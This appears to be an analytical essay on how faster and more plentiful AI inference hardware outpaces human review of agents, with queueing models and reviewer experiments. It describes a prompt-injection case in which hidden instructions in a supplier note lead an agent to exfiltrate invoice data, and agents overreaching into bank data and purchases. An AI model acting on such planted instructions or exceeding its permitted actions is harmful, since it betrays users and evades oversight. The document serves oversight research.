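Analysts have usually counted AI chips by their arithmetic speed, which is a poor guide to decode performance. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduces Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which also accounts for memory and for communication between chips. This change makes a large difference for recent hardware. *More Performance From Every Byte* (Elmeleegy, 2026), a post on Nvidia's blog, reports that a Vera Rubin GPU has only about 3% more memory than its predecessor but produces up to 30 times as much agent output per dollar on AgentX. Analysts could not have predicted a gain that large from the chip's arithmetic speed or its memory capacity.

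Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* combines the index with data on chip sales. Li estimates that the world's capacity to run agents, counting all chips sold to date, grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic, which is commonly used for inference, grew 2.6-fold. Li attributes the faster growth in agent capacity largely to newer chips and expects it to slow.

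After a year, the average unit of arithmetic supported about 1.8 times as much inference (4.6 divided by 2.6). This factor alone understates the role of new chips, because they also supplied much of the extra arithmetic. The computing power of chips sold each quarter rose roughly sixfold in 2023 but has risen only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You).

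Chip capacity sets only the maximum number of agents that can run at once. The same chips can also train models, answer chat requests or generate video, and a count of chips does not show how many are used for each purpose.

### An estimate of the agent population

Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, describe an attempt by Epoch AI to turn the supply of chips into a number of agents. They define an agent as one continuously running session of a model like those behind Claude Code or Codex. The calculation has three steps:

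1. Project how much high-bandwidth memory (HBM) manufacturers will ship from 2025 through 2027. This is the fast memory that sits beside the processor in most AI chips, and its supply limits how many chips can be made.
2. Convert the memory into a number of chips equivalent to Nvidia's GB300. At 278 GB per chip, every 278 million GB is enough for a million chips.
3. Multiply the number of chips by the number of agents each can run at once.

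The third step, the number of agents each chip can run, depends on the model and greatly affects the total. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimates 30 to 170 million agents on frontier models, including 30 to 60 million on Claude Fable 5, and about 1.9 billion on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper Chinese model. The same hardware can therefore run at least 30 times as many DeepSeek agents as Fable agents.

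Epoch AI also converts the number of agents into an equivalent number of workers. An agent that never stops works 168 hours a week, or 4.2 times as long as someone with a 40-hour job. By this conversion, the frontier agents would work as many hours as 140 to 720 million full-time employees, and the DeepSeek agents as many as 8 billion. The comparison doesn't account for how much an agent gets done in an hour or how good the work is.

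Measurements of actual systems vary even more than Epoch AI's estimates. Artificial Analysis's AA-AgentPerf benchmark replays coding agents' sessions to find the most agents a system can serve per megawatt. Each agent must receive tokens at a minimum speed, and the wait for the first token must stay below a limit. The table compares the first results, reported by the trade publication Forkast, with Nvidia's figures for the Kimi K3 model. The watts per agent are calculated from the other numbers.

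| System | Minimum speed per agent | Agents per megawatt | Watts per agent | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 NVL72 | 20 tokens a second | 91,507 | 11 | Forkast |
| H200 | 20 tokens a second | about 4,600 | about 220 | Forkast |
| AMD MI355X | 20 tokens a second | 3,551 | 282 | Forkast |
| Vera Rubin NVL72, Kimi K3 | 50 tokens a second | about 10,100 | 99 | NVIDIA |
| GB300 NVL72, Kimi K3 | 50 tokens a second | 800 | 1,250 | NVIDIA |

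A GB300 system needs about as much power per agent as an LED bulb in one test, and about as much as a small electric heater in the other. This ratio of more than 100 cannot be attributed to any one cause, because the tests differ in both workload and required speed. It does show that the number of chips alone is a poor indicator of how many agents they can run. The AMD result may also understate that system's performance, because Artificial Analysis configured it without the manufacturer's help.

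Epoch AI's estimate could be too high for the near future because chips might sit in warehouses while companies finish the data centres, and companies will use many of the chips for training and research. In a separate revenue calculation, Li and Bye assume that only 20% of the computing power serves paying customers. Applying the same share to the agents reduces the estimate to 6 to 34 million on frontier models, or 380 million on DeepSeek V4 Pro.

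The estimate could also be too low. If the second step converts by memory alone, it would miss most of the extra agents that Vera Rubin chips can run with nearly the same memory. An estimate based on HBM also leaves out Groq's and Cerebras's SRAM chips, which probably add little to the total but run the agents with the shortest review windows.

### How much agents are used

These figures describe what the hardware could support. AI companies do not routinely publish how many agents are running, so the evidence on actual use is indirect. SemiAnalysis reports that agents now dominate the inference done for customers, and that businesses' spending on OpenAI's agents overtook their spending on ChatGPT in April 2026.

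Growth inside OpenAI has been faster still. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports in October 2026 that the use of coding agents by OpenAI's researchers had recently been doubling about every month. Epoch AI valued the usage at API prices, the rates that outside developers pay, so that it could add up tokens from different models. The total is therefore not necessarily what OpenAI spent. Epoch AI estimated the growth rate by identifying the dates when the trend changed and fitting a separate rate to each period, so the latest rate may rest on only a few months of data.

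Usage that doubles every month grows 64-fold in six months and about 4,100-fold in a year. With capacity growing 4.6-fold a year, no large group could sustain that rate for long. OpenAI's researchers are also unusual users, because they work for the company that makes the agents and presumably face fewer limits on cost than anyone else. Their usage is better evidence of how much agent work skilled people can find when tokens are nearly free than of how much an ordinary company will buy.

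### Shortage or glut

In May 2026, demand seemed to be well ahead of supply. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, estimated trends in the world's inference capacity and found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster. The piece is part of an Epoch AI series of its staff's more informal opinions. *What is the AI compute crunch*, a Scientific American interview with the compute researcher Lennart Heim, reports that developers had by then noticed limits on how much they could use a model and blocks on tools made by other companies. TSMC had announced in January that it would spend up to $56 billion on new capacity in 2026, and its customers still wanted more.

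Elmeleegy wrote in November that memory supplies were tightening and prices rising, and that this would continue in the near term. A shortage of HBM limits both the number of GPUs and the space for the long histories that agents need to keep in their KV caches. Epoch AI estimates that spending on computing power is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. The total computing power of new chips is growing only about 2.5-fold a year, so these two companies may be leaving a smaller share for everyone else.

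A severe shortage should push prices up, but so far the price of a token has fallen. Fortune points out that impressive new models have not caused sustained price rises. Scarcity and falling token prices can coexist for a while, because sellers can limit usage, software can produce more tokens from the same chips, and customers can switch to smaller models. But Ramp's figures make it unlikely that a lack of chips was holding back most businesses in September.

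Apollo's *Slowing Token Spend Shows Compute Demand Isn’t Unlimited*, a note from an investment firm, reports that growth in spending on tokens has slowed and suggests that demand for computing power may exist only when it is effectively free. The slowdown is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because spending is price multiplied by quantity. When the price falls by 41%, as it did in Ramp's data, customers have to buy 69% more tokens to keep their spending level. Spending growth could therefore slow while the number of agents at work continued to rise.

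The main reason to expect a glut is the amount of revenue the new chips would have to earn. Li and Bye calculate that, even with only a fifth of the chips serving paying customers, they could produce output worth $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year at current API prices. That is about 25 to 50 times the combined annualised revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI, which Stewart's figures put at $105 billion. If the leading developers' revenue keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach about $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027.

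The top of the revenue range is twice the bottom, as in the range of 30 to 60 million agents on Claude Fable 5. If the two ranges correspond, each agent would have to bring in about $440,000 a year, or $50 an hour, around the clock. Some work is certainly worth that much, but it is unclear whether millions of agents could find enough of it. Duane McMullen, a commenter on the post, objects that API prices will not stay at current levels. If they fell 13-fold, an agent would need to earn only about $4 an hour, and the same chips would bring in $0.2 to $0.4 trillion. It would then be much easier to find work for the agents but harder to pay for the data centres.

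### When a price fall raises total use

A lower price nearly always leads people to use more of something. How much more depends on the elasticity of demand, which can be written as *e* in a simple formula:

*Q* = *kP*⁻ᵉ

Here *Q* is the quantity people use, *P* is the price and *k* is a constant. Suppose the price falls 13-fold. If *e* is 0.5, use rises 3.6-fold and total spending falls by 72%. If *e* is 1, use rises 13-fold and spending stays the same. If *e* is 1.5, use rises 47-fold and spending rises 3.6-fold.

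CatalystNeuro expects cheaper AI to increase total spending and cites the Jevons paradox, named after a nineteenth-century economist who observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's consumption of coal. In the formula, spending rises when *e* is greater than 1. This threshold matters less to someone supervising agents than to investors, who want to know whether revenue will cover the cost of the chips. The number of agents can rise whenever *e* is above zero, even if the companies that sell the tokens lose money.

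Lower prices raise demand strongly when there is a lot of work that nobody would pay for at the old price. CatalystNeuro gives the example of reading every scientific paper on a topic, which means running a good-enough model thousands of times. But a company with 50 support requests a day will not receive more when tokens get cheaper. It might use several agents on each request, or a stronger model, or it might just pay less.

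During a chip shortage, the number of agents depends mainly on how many the chips can run, and price matters less. A more efficient chip then lets more agents run almost immediately, because customers are already waiting for capacity. In a glut, the same chip leads to more agents only if its owner lowers the price and customers have more work for agents to do.

How much demand rises when tokens get cheaper also depends on what else a task requires. Another commenter on Roodman and Bye's post, who writes as Mira, notes that finished work includes retries, checks and a person's time to sign off the result, and expects the price of these to fall much more slowly than the price of tokens. Suppose a job costs $10 in tokens and $30 in a reviewer's time. A 13-fold fall in the price of tokens cuts the total from $40 to about $31, which would probably not lead to many more jobs. But the reviewer's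 share of the cost rises from 75% to 97%. If the company dropped the review, the price of the job would fall from $31 to 77 cents. Cheap inference may therefore increase the number of agents most where companies decide that nobody needs to check the work, or where an automated monitor can check it for a few cents.

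## Models of the time left for human review

Few studies have directly measured how faster chips affect the people who review agents' work. Most estimates come from simple models that combine real data with assumptions.

### Reading speed and writing speed

Someone who reads everything an agent writes gets through about five tokens a second. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found that adults read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute, with most between 175 and 300. The average equals 5.3 tokens a second, slightly below the estimate of six in *Why We Need More Compute for Inference*. Speed-reading would not help much, because nobody can read 1,000 words a minute, or 22 tokens a second, without losing much of the meaning.

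Checking a text for mistakes takes longer than reading it. Brysbaert describes a test in which students had to mark the one out-of-place word planted near the end of each short passage of ordinary prose. A group who took it in 1978 managed 130 words a minute, or 2.9 tokens a second. A reviewer of unfamiliar code would probably be slower.

In mid-2026, a leading model on a standard service wrote about ten times as fast as an average adult reads, so agents were already outpacing their readers before specialised chips contributed much. The fastest service for a frontier model reached about 140 times reading speed, and the record for a small model was about 650 times. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) covers about 4,300 sessions from 43 developers who used Claude Code and Codex in their daily work. On average, an agent took 4.3 minutes to handle a request. Based on the totals in the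 data, it wrote roughly 4,600 tokens in that time, which would take nearly 15 minutes to read. Some of that text was reasoning that the logs store in encrypted form, so the developers could not have read it.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that agents already produce actions and intermediate output faster than users can meaningfully review them. If so, reviewers have to choose what to look at, and actions per minute matter more to them than tokens per second.

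### Why agents speed up less than their chips

An agent's step consists of writing and waiting. If it writes *n* tokens at *s* tokens a second and then waits *t* seconds for a tool, the step takes

*T* = *n*/*s* + *t*

Suppose that in one step an agent writes 800 tokens at 100 a second, then waits 4 seconds for a tool. The step takes 12 seconds. A chip that generates 3,000 tokens a second cuts the writing time from 8 seconds to about 0.3, and the step to about 4.3. A chip 30 times as fast therefore makes the agent only about 2.8 times as fast. No chip could make the agent more than three times as fast, because the tool would still take 4 seconds.

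Real agents vary widely in how much of their time they spend running the model. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) reports a share of 71% to 98% across a set of benchmarks, so an infinitely fast model would make those agents between 3.4 and 50 times as fast. In *AgentCgroup* (2026), which also counts the time needed to start up the agent and its isolated workspace, the model accounts for 40% to 45% of a coding task, so a faster chip could speed up the task by a factor of 1.8 at most. The figures in *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (2026) fall in between, with tools taking 13% to 48% of the time. One application in *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) spent 90% of its time running experiments, so a faster model would hardly speed it up.

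These averages don't show the bursts of activity that matter most to a reviewer. In the data from Zhu and colleagues, tools took about 60% of the agents' working time, but 85% of that tool time came from the 4% of calls that lasted longer than a minute. The median step had 4.9 seconds of model time and 0.1 seconds of tool time. An agent might therefore wait ten minutes for a test run and then take a dozen actions in a minute. A faster chip would shorten the time between those actions but not the test run. The median Codex step wrote 184 tokens, which takes about 3 seconds at the median decode speed, after an estimated 3.1-second wait for the first token. A chip that speeds up only decode wouldn't shorten that wait, so even infinitely fast decode would only roughly halve the step's duration.

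The waiting time can also change. When OpenAI moved a coding model to Cerebras hardware, the model's speed rose from about 65 tokens a second to nearly 1,000, and the software around it became the bottleneck (Yu and Nathan, 2026, *Speeding up agentic workflows with WebSockets in the Responses API*). OpenAI's engineers kept a permanent connection open, stopped reprocessing the whole conversation at every step and made some of the safety classifiers check only new input. These changes made agents' work up to 40% faster. If engineers could cut the tool time in the illustrative step from 4 seconds to 1, the same chip would make the agent more than nine times as fast. Estimates based on today's tools may therefore understate how fast agents will become.

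### How many reviewers a company needs

Suppose a company runs 100 of the illustrative agents without a break, sends 1% of their steps to a person, and allows two minutes for each review. At 12 seconds a step, the agents take 500 steps a minute and generate five requests for review, which fully occupy ten reviewers. In general, the number of reviewers is

*R* = *Nfr*/*T*

where *N* is the number of agents, *f* the share of steps that go to a person, *r* the length of a review and *T* the length of a step. When the fast chip cuts *T* to 4.3 seconds, *R* rises to about 28. If the company keeps its ten reviewers, it can send them only about 0.36% of steps, and almost two thirds of the steps that used to get a review no longer do.

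*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for institutions whose reviewers have fixed hours, proves a more general version of this result. If demand for review grows at a constant rate and the backlog stays bounded, the share of work reviewed must shrink towards zero at the same rate. Tool time limits how often a faster chip can have this effect, but it doesn't limit the number of agents. If the illustrative company also ran 4.6 times as many agents, matching Li's estimate of one year's growth in capacity, ten reviewers could cover less than 0.08% of steps.

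The formula assumes that agents carry on working while they wait for a verdict. Research on drones offers a version for machines that stop and wait. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, start from an existing formula for the number of vehicles one operator can handle:

*FO* = *NT*/*IT* + 1

*FO* stands for "fan-out", *NT* is how long a vehicle can operate without attention, and *IT* is how long the operator needs to deal with it. An illustrative agent works for 1,200 seconds between two-minute reviews, so one person could handle 11 such agents. With the fast chip, it works for only 427 seconds, and one person could handle between four and five. The company would need about 9 reviewers without the fast chip and 22 with it. These numbers are somewhat lower than the earlier estimates because an agent makes no new requests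 while it waits for review.

Cummings and Mitchell then tested the formula with operators who supervised four simulated drones, and found it too optimistic. Predicted capacity fell by up to 67% once they counted the time that vehicles spent waiting, mainly because operators had not noticed that a vehicle needed them. The drop was still 36% when the drones were highly automated and people dealt only with exceptions. An agent that stops at a gate sends a request, so people are probably less likely to overlook it than an agent they are only watching.

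### Waiting lines

In practice, ten fully occupied reviewers could not keep up with five requests a minute, because requests arrive unevenly. Time lost in a quiet minute is gone, while the backlog from a busy minute remains. For a single reviewer, Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a standard result from queueing theory:

*W* = *ρ*/(1 − *ρ*) × (1 + *c*²)/2 × *m*

Here *W* is the average wait before a review starts, *ρ* is the share of time the reviewer is busy, *m* is the average length of a review, and *c* measures how much review lengths vary. If reviews average two minutes and *c* is 1, requests wait two minutes on average when the reviewer is busy half the time. The average wait rises to 18 minutes when the reviewer is busy 90% of the time and 38 minutes at 95%, and it grows without limit as *ρ* approaches 100%.

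A team with a shared queue does much better, though it reaches the same cliff. Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, gives the formula for a team. Applied to the illustrative company before it buys the fast chip, it yields these waits:

| Reviewers (illustrative) | Share of time busy | Average wait before a review starts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | grows without limit |
| 11 | 91% | 82 seconds |
| 12 | 83% | 27 seconds |
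| 14 | 71% | 5 seconds |

A team of 14 seems large enough before the switch to the fast chip. After the switch, it would receive about 14 requests a minute and clear seven, so more than 400 would be waiting after an hour. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which operators did significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. To stay below that level, the company would need about 15 reviewers before the switch and about 41 after it. The real waits could be longer than those in the table, because the formula assumes that requests arrive independently, and a hundred agents with the same faulty instruction might all ask for help at once.

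Overloaded reviewers may also lower their standards. In the model by Bartolucci and Vivo, a review takes time away from everything else in the queue, so a rational reviewer under pressure checks fewer items and spends less time on each. Some missed mistakes come back later as extra work, which lengthens the queue further.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates how fatigue affects a person reviewing a set of 125 agent actions. The simulated reviewer is perfectly reliable for a fixed number of reviews, after which each further review lowers the chance of catching a dangerous action by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. When fatigue set in after 25 reviews, sending every action to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through, while sending 64% of the actions let 42% through. An attacker could exploit this by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones.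 Turan notes that the result follows from the assumed fatigue curve and still needs a study with real people. The result suggests that a company with faster agents might lose safety, as well as money, if it keeps reviewing the same share of actions with the same staff.

### When the agent waits, and when it doesn't

The designer of an approval gate decides how long an agent waits for human review, so fast chips do not eliminate that time. In an example from Besanson, the software holds an agent's order worth €50,000 or more for up to ten minutes and rejects it if no manager has answered by then.

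An agent on a faster chip misses more steps each time it pauses for review. In a two-minute pause, the illustrative agent used to miss 10 steps, and with the fast chip it misses 28. If it pauses once every 100 steps, the fast chip still makes it 2.4 times as fast overall. If it pauses once every ten steps, it is only about 1.5 times as fast, and a manager who has paid for fast hardware will question the need for the review gate.

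The literature shows signs of this pressure. Zhu and colleagues found that almost a fifth of the time Codex spent on tool calls was not spent running the tools. They suspect that approvals cause some of the longest gaps, and recommend faster automatic approval. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that the cost of oversight can undermine the main reason for using an agent, its ability to work on its own. Neither source shows that companies have removed gates because of faster chips.

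The incentive to do without people also exists when models run at ordinary speeds. In the sessions studied by Zhu and colleagues, developers accounted for 64% of the time, mostly between requests, and the model's writing for under 15%, even when gaps longer than an hour are counted as one hour. A model that wrote instantly would have shortened those sessions by about a seventh, while halving the developers' time would have saved more than twice as much.

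A company can reduce the delay from approval gates without removing them. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) proposes software that tracks which of an agent's planned actions depend on one another. The software would hold the action that needs approval and let the agent continue with unrelated work. If the agent has two minutes of such work, a two-minute review causes no delay. But it is hard to know which actions are really unrelated, and a mistake lets the agent build on an action that the reviewer then refuses. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a limit on each reviewer's load. When requests exceed it, the system would have to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or bring in more reviewers. Mitchell and colleagues go further and want developers to build in deliberate friction, so that users have to stop and think.

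Without a gate, review works only if the wait and the review together take less time than the harm takes to become irreversible. The chip often doesn't affect how long the harm takes. If a bank settles a payment after an hour, a reviewer has an hour to cancel it, however fast the agent writes. The chip matters when the agent's own later steps make the harm irreversible, as releasing the login code would in the auth.ts example. Suppose the release comes ten steps after a faulty edit. On the old chip, at 12 seconds a step, a reviewer has two minutes, just enough for one review if nothing else is in the queue. On the new chip, at 4.3 seconds a step, the release happens after 43 seconds. A faster agent can also repeat a mistake more times during a review. An agent that sends a wrong email to a customer at every step would send 10 during a two-minute review on the old chip and 28 on the new one.

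### Fast chips or cheap chips

All this assumes that companies will want to run agents on fast hardware. The technology business writer Ben Thompson doubts it in Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* (2026). Thompson distinguishes "answer inference", in which a person is waiting for a reply, from "agentic inference", in which a computer carries out a task. Speed is valuable for answer inference because people are impatient. Delays matter little for an agent that works overnight, but it needs a great deal of memory for its context and history. Thompson therefore expects most agents to run on slower, cheaper memory with processors that are just good enough. Thompson sees fast coding agents as a temporary exception, because programmers still define the work and check it.

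So far, programmers have paid a lot for speed. *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please* (Xie, Nanos and Kan, 2026) reports that 80% of SemiAnalysis' own spending on AI in April 2026 went on the fast mode of Claude Opus 4.6, which cost six times the normal price for 2.5 times the speed. When a more capable version came out without a fast mode, many of the firm's engineers refused to switch. The 80% figure comes from one firm and overstates how much it used fast mode. If the other 20% went on the same model at the normal price, fast mode supplied only about 40% of the tokens. The larger problem with this evidence is that the engineers were waiting at their desks for answers, and Thompson agrees that speed is valuable in that situation.

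Competition is a better reason to expect demand for fast agents that nobody is watching. Cerebras' *Why the AI race shifted to speed* describes a hypothetical start-up that uses fast inference to release its product in three weeks and is earning at a rate of $10 million a year by week eight, while an equally talented rival is still learning from its first release. Cerebras sells fast chips, and its real-world evidence is weak. It cites figures from the payments company Stripe showing that twice as many companies as in 2024 reached that level of revenue within three months of launch, but coding agents of any speed might explain the increase. Still, the underlying argument does not depend on people being impatient. A job of 10,000 illustrative steps, each of which needs the result of the last, takes 33 hours on the old chip and 12 on the new one. A security team that has to repair a flaw before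 an attacker finds it would pay to save that time even if nobody was watching the agent work.

Customers will probably buy both kinds of hardware, using fast chips for urgent work and cheap ones for the rest, which may well be the larger part. Either kind can produce more work than the same reviewers can check. The example company would need 28 reviewers whether its 100 agents became 2.8 times as fast or it used cheap chips to run 280 agents at the old speed.

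With fast agents, each pause loses more work, and some review windows close before a review can finish. Using many slow agents leaves each window as long as it was, but reviewers have to familiarise themselves with nearly three times as many separate jobs and may not notice which of them needs attention. However, if Thompson is right that delays hardly matter for slow agents, then delays at a review gate hardly matter either. An overnight job that can tolerate slow memory can usually tolerate a two-minute review, provided that the company pays a reviewer to work overnight.

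## Experiments on people who review machine decisions

Staffing models treat the length and quality of a review as fixed. Experiments can measure what reviewers catch in the time they have, and in 2026 several research groups ran them on people who approve agents' actions or check agents' code. None of them both varied the agent's speed and counted the faults that reviewers missed. The argument that faster chips make reviewers worse therefore relies on studies of other factors, such as deadlines for reviewers or changes in how often faults occur.

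### Approving an agent's next step

An approval prompt usually shows only the next action, which can look harmless. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an outside auditor only summary totals. The agent follows instructions that an attacker has hidden in a supplier's note and copies the full invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has allowed both the tool and the recipient, so only someone who knows how the agent made the file can see the problem.

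Hossain and colleagues put requests like this to 80 unpaid volunteers. Each volunteer saw one of four screens and made 12 decisions, half of them on requests that broke the user's instructions.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
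| The details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Approval of unsafe requests fell by 31 percentage points from the first screen, a short prompt, to the last. Approval of legitimate requests fell by only 6 points, so people were better at telling the two apart with the last screen. But at the median pace, a reviewer could get through only 108 requests an hour with that screen, compared with about 220 with the first. A company whose reviewers cannot keep up with its agents will be tempted to use the short prompt, even though people using it approved more than half of the unsafe requests.

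Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested 113 Americans who did not work in software. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. The day's goals required 11 of these actions. The other seven went beyond the goals, for example by reading the user's bank transactions or buying a $25 lounge pass. People who had to approve every action let through 40% of the overreach and took about 8 seconds per decision. Some of the overreach was arguably helpful, such as a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% of this group approved. Only 21% approved a public post about the user's travels. The participants had no money or data of their own at stake.

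Another group in Yan's study first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. A "never" rule works however fast the agent acts, because nobody has to read anything. But participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and mostly approved the action when prompted. They blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the people who were asked to approve each action. Yan recruited part of the rules group later, without random assignment, which weakens the comparison a little.

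### Over-reliance on work that looks finished

Reviewing finished code is a different job, because the agent has already reported success. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six Python tasks each, with a coding agent to help. The agent wrote correct code in two tasks, made a mistake that the automatic checks caught in two, and made a mistake that the checks missed in the other two. The participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

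The reviewers fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where they did not, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. A company could not rely on its reviewers to say when a review was beyond their ability. Programming skill helped. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%. Experience with AI agents did not help.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. They set their own pace, and fixing a defect takes time, so some of the extra minutes probably came after they found it. The difference therefore does not establish that more time leads to better review.

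Reviewers also seem to stay alert for only a short time after seeing an agent fail, though the samples are small. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between.

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed human-written code, some of it falsely labelled as AI-generated. Participants looked at labelled code for up to 60% longer when it was complex, but scanned it no more thoroughly. The researchers did not measure how many faults participants found. In a study of deliberate deception, Li, Dai and colleagues' *Are You Sure?* (2026), only 8.6% of 303 participants noticed that an attacker had turned an agent against them.

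### Less time to decide

The closest test of AI speed itself is *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026), in which 240 people did writing or advice tasks with a chatbot that began answering after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. The wait made no measurable difference to how many prompts people sent or how often they copied the answers. But people who waited 2 seconds rated the answers' thoughtfulness at 5.8 out of 7, against 6.1 for those who waited longer, although the same model wrote all the answers.

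If this carried over to agents, people might be slightly more suspicious of a faster agent, which would help oversight. But the participants were using the answers rather than reviewing them, and Tan and colleagues planted no errors for them to find. The researchers also varied only the wait for the first token, after which text appeared at 25 tokens a second for everyone.

Setting a deadline for the reviewer comes closer to the conditions of an overloaded queue. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), 28 participants assessed pathology images with AI advice, with and without time pressure. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it fully), average reliance rose from 0.49 to 0.55 under time pressure, about half a standard deviation, while confidence hardly changed. Greater reliance is harmful only when the advice is wrong, but *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted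 Decision Making* (2024) found that time pressure also made people worse at telling good AI advice from bad and slightly lowered their accuracy. The threat of losing money instead made participants take 40% longer over their initial decisions.

Slow agents also cause problems, because the people supervising them turn to other things. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched 12 employees of a large technology firm use Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that operates a web browser. Many of them wanted to leave the agent running, do something else and review the result later, largely because it was slow. One said it was hard to go back after missing a point. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed a user who scrolled through YouTube while a coding agent worked. Faster inference could therefore help someone supervising a single agent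 pay attention, even if it overwhelms someone handling requests from a hundred. Researchers could test this by replaying the same agent session at several speeds with the same planted faults.

### Rare faults and constant prompts

Half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' experiment were unsafe. In real work the share is presumably far lower, and people miss more faults when faults are rare. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed experiments in which students looked for cancerous cells among images of white blood cells. In one experiment with 57 students, some worked mainly on sets in which only 10% of the cells were cancerous. Although these students had practised with feedback and knew the percentage, they missed an average of 51% of the cancerous cells. When cancerous cells were common, students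 missed fewer of them but raised more false alarms.

Extra reviewers do not necessarily solve this. If each of three reviewers independently misses a fault with probability *m*, a majority vote misses it with probability

3*m*² − 2*m*³

If three reviewers make independent errors and each misses 30% of faults, a majority vote reduces misses to about 22%. If each misses 51%, the vote raises misses slightly, to 51.5%. The students' results fitted this pattern, because a majority vote of seven missed more cancerous cells than the average individual did. A company could instead let any one of three reviewers block an action, which would cut misses from 51% to 13% if their errors were independent. But false alarms would nearly triple, and Epping and colleagues argue that rare faults make everyone err in the same direction.

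Even accurate reviewers would raise many false alarms. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 requests are unsafe, and the reviewers do as well as Hossain and colleagues' volunteers did with the best screen. They would stop 76 of the unsafe requests but also refuse about 1,400 legitimate ones, or about 18 for every unsafe request they stop. Few companies would tolerate that for long, so their reviewers would probably learn to approve more.

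People also stop paying attention to frequent warnings that rarely matter. The best-known example is doctors, who often override alerts from hospital software. For agents, most of the evidence comes from complaints rather than experiments. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents causing trouble with files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking, and some said the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt did not make clear what the action would do. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but a user who approves it allows whatever is in the script. The reports come only from people who had problems, so they can't show how common this is. In the broader but purely observational data of *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), reviewers' approval of agents' code changes rose from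 30.1% to 36.8% as they gained experience.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

A clearer summary of an agent's work saves time but does not reliably improve decisions. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' last study, with 12 people, tested a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster, by about 0.65 standard deviations, but accuracy barely improved, and those who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right. Hossain and colleagues' consequence screen was more promising. People using it approved unsafe requests 8 percentage points less often than people using a log of the same facts, though the plausible range runs from 20 points less often to 4 points more often. Where the danger depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each display. The summaries in that experiment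 were always correct, which a company could not guarantee.

Summaries seem to work better when the reviewer has a fixed checklist. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant that cites the relevant passages in court filings about debts. With it, reviewers made 47% to 62% fewer errors on three of the legal requirements and generally finished 24% to 34% sooner. People who review agents' actions rarely have such a clear checklist.

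Another approach is to make people think before they accept an answer. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues had 214 people review AI-written plans and drafts, some with planted errors. Some participants first had to answer questions about the plan's assumptions, about what would happen if a step changed, or both. None of these significantly reduced over-reliance compared with no questions. Questions about assumptions did better than "what if" questions in the simple comparison, but after adjustment for differences between participants and tasks, they were associated with less accurate feedback than no questions. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which three interventions of this kind also failed to reduce bias, among 373 people who assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

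Changing the kind of support the AI gives may help more. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), people classified illegal online content with AI support. When the AI was wrong, "evaluative" support, which sets out evidence for and against the options instead of recommending one, cut the odds of a more serious misclassification by 78%. An approval prompt could similarly list reasons for and against allowing an action.

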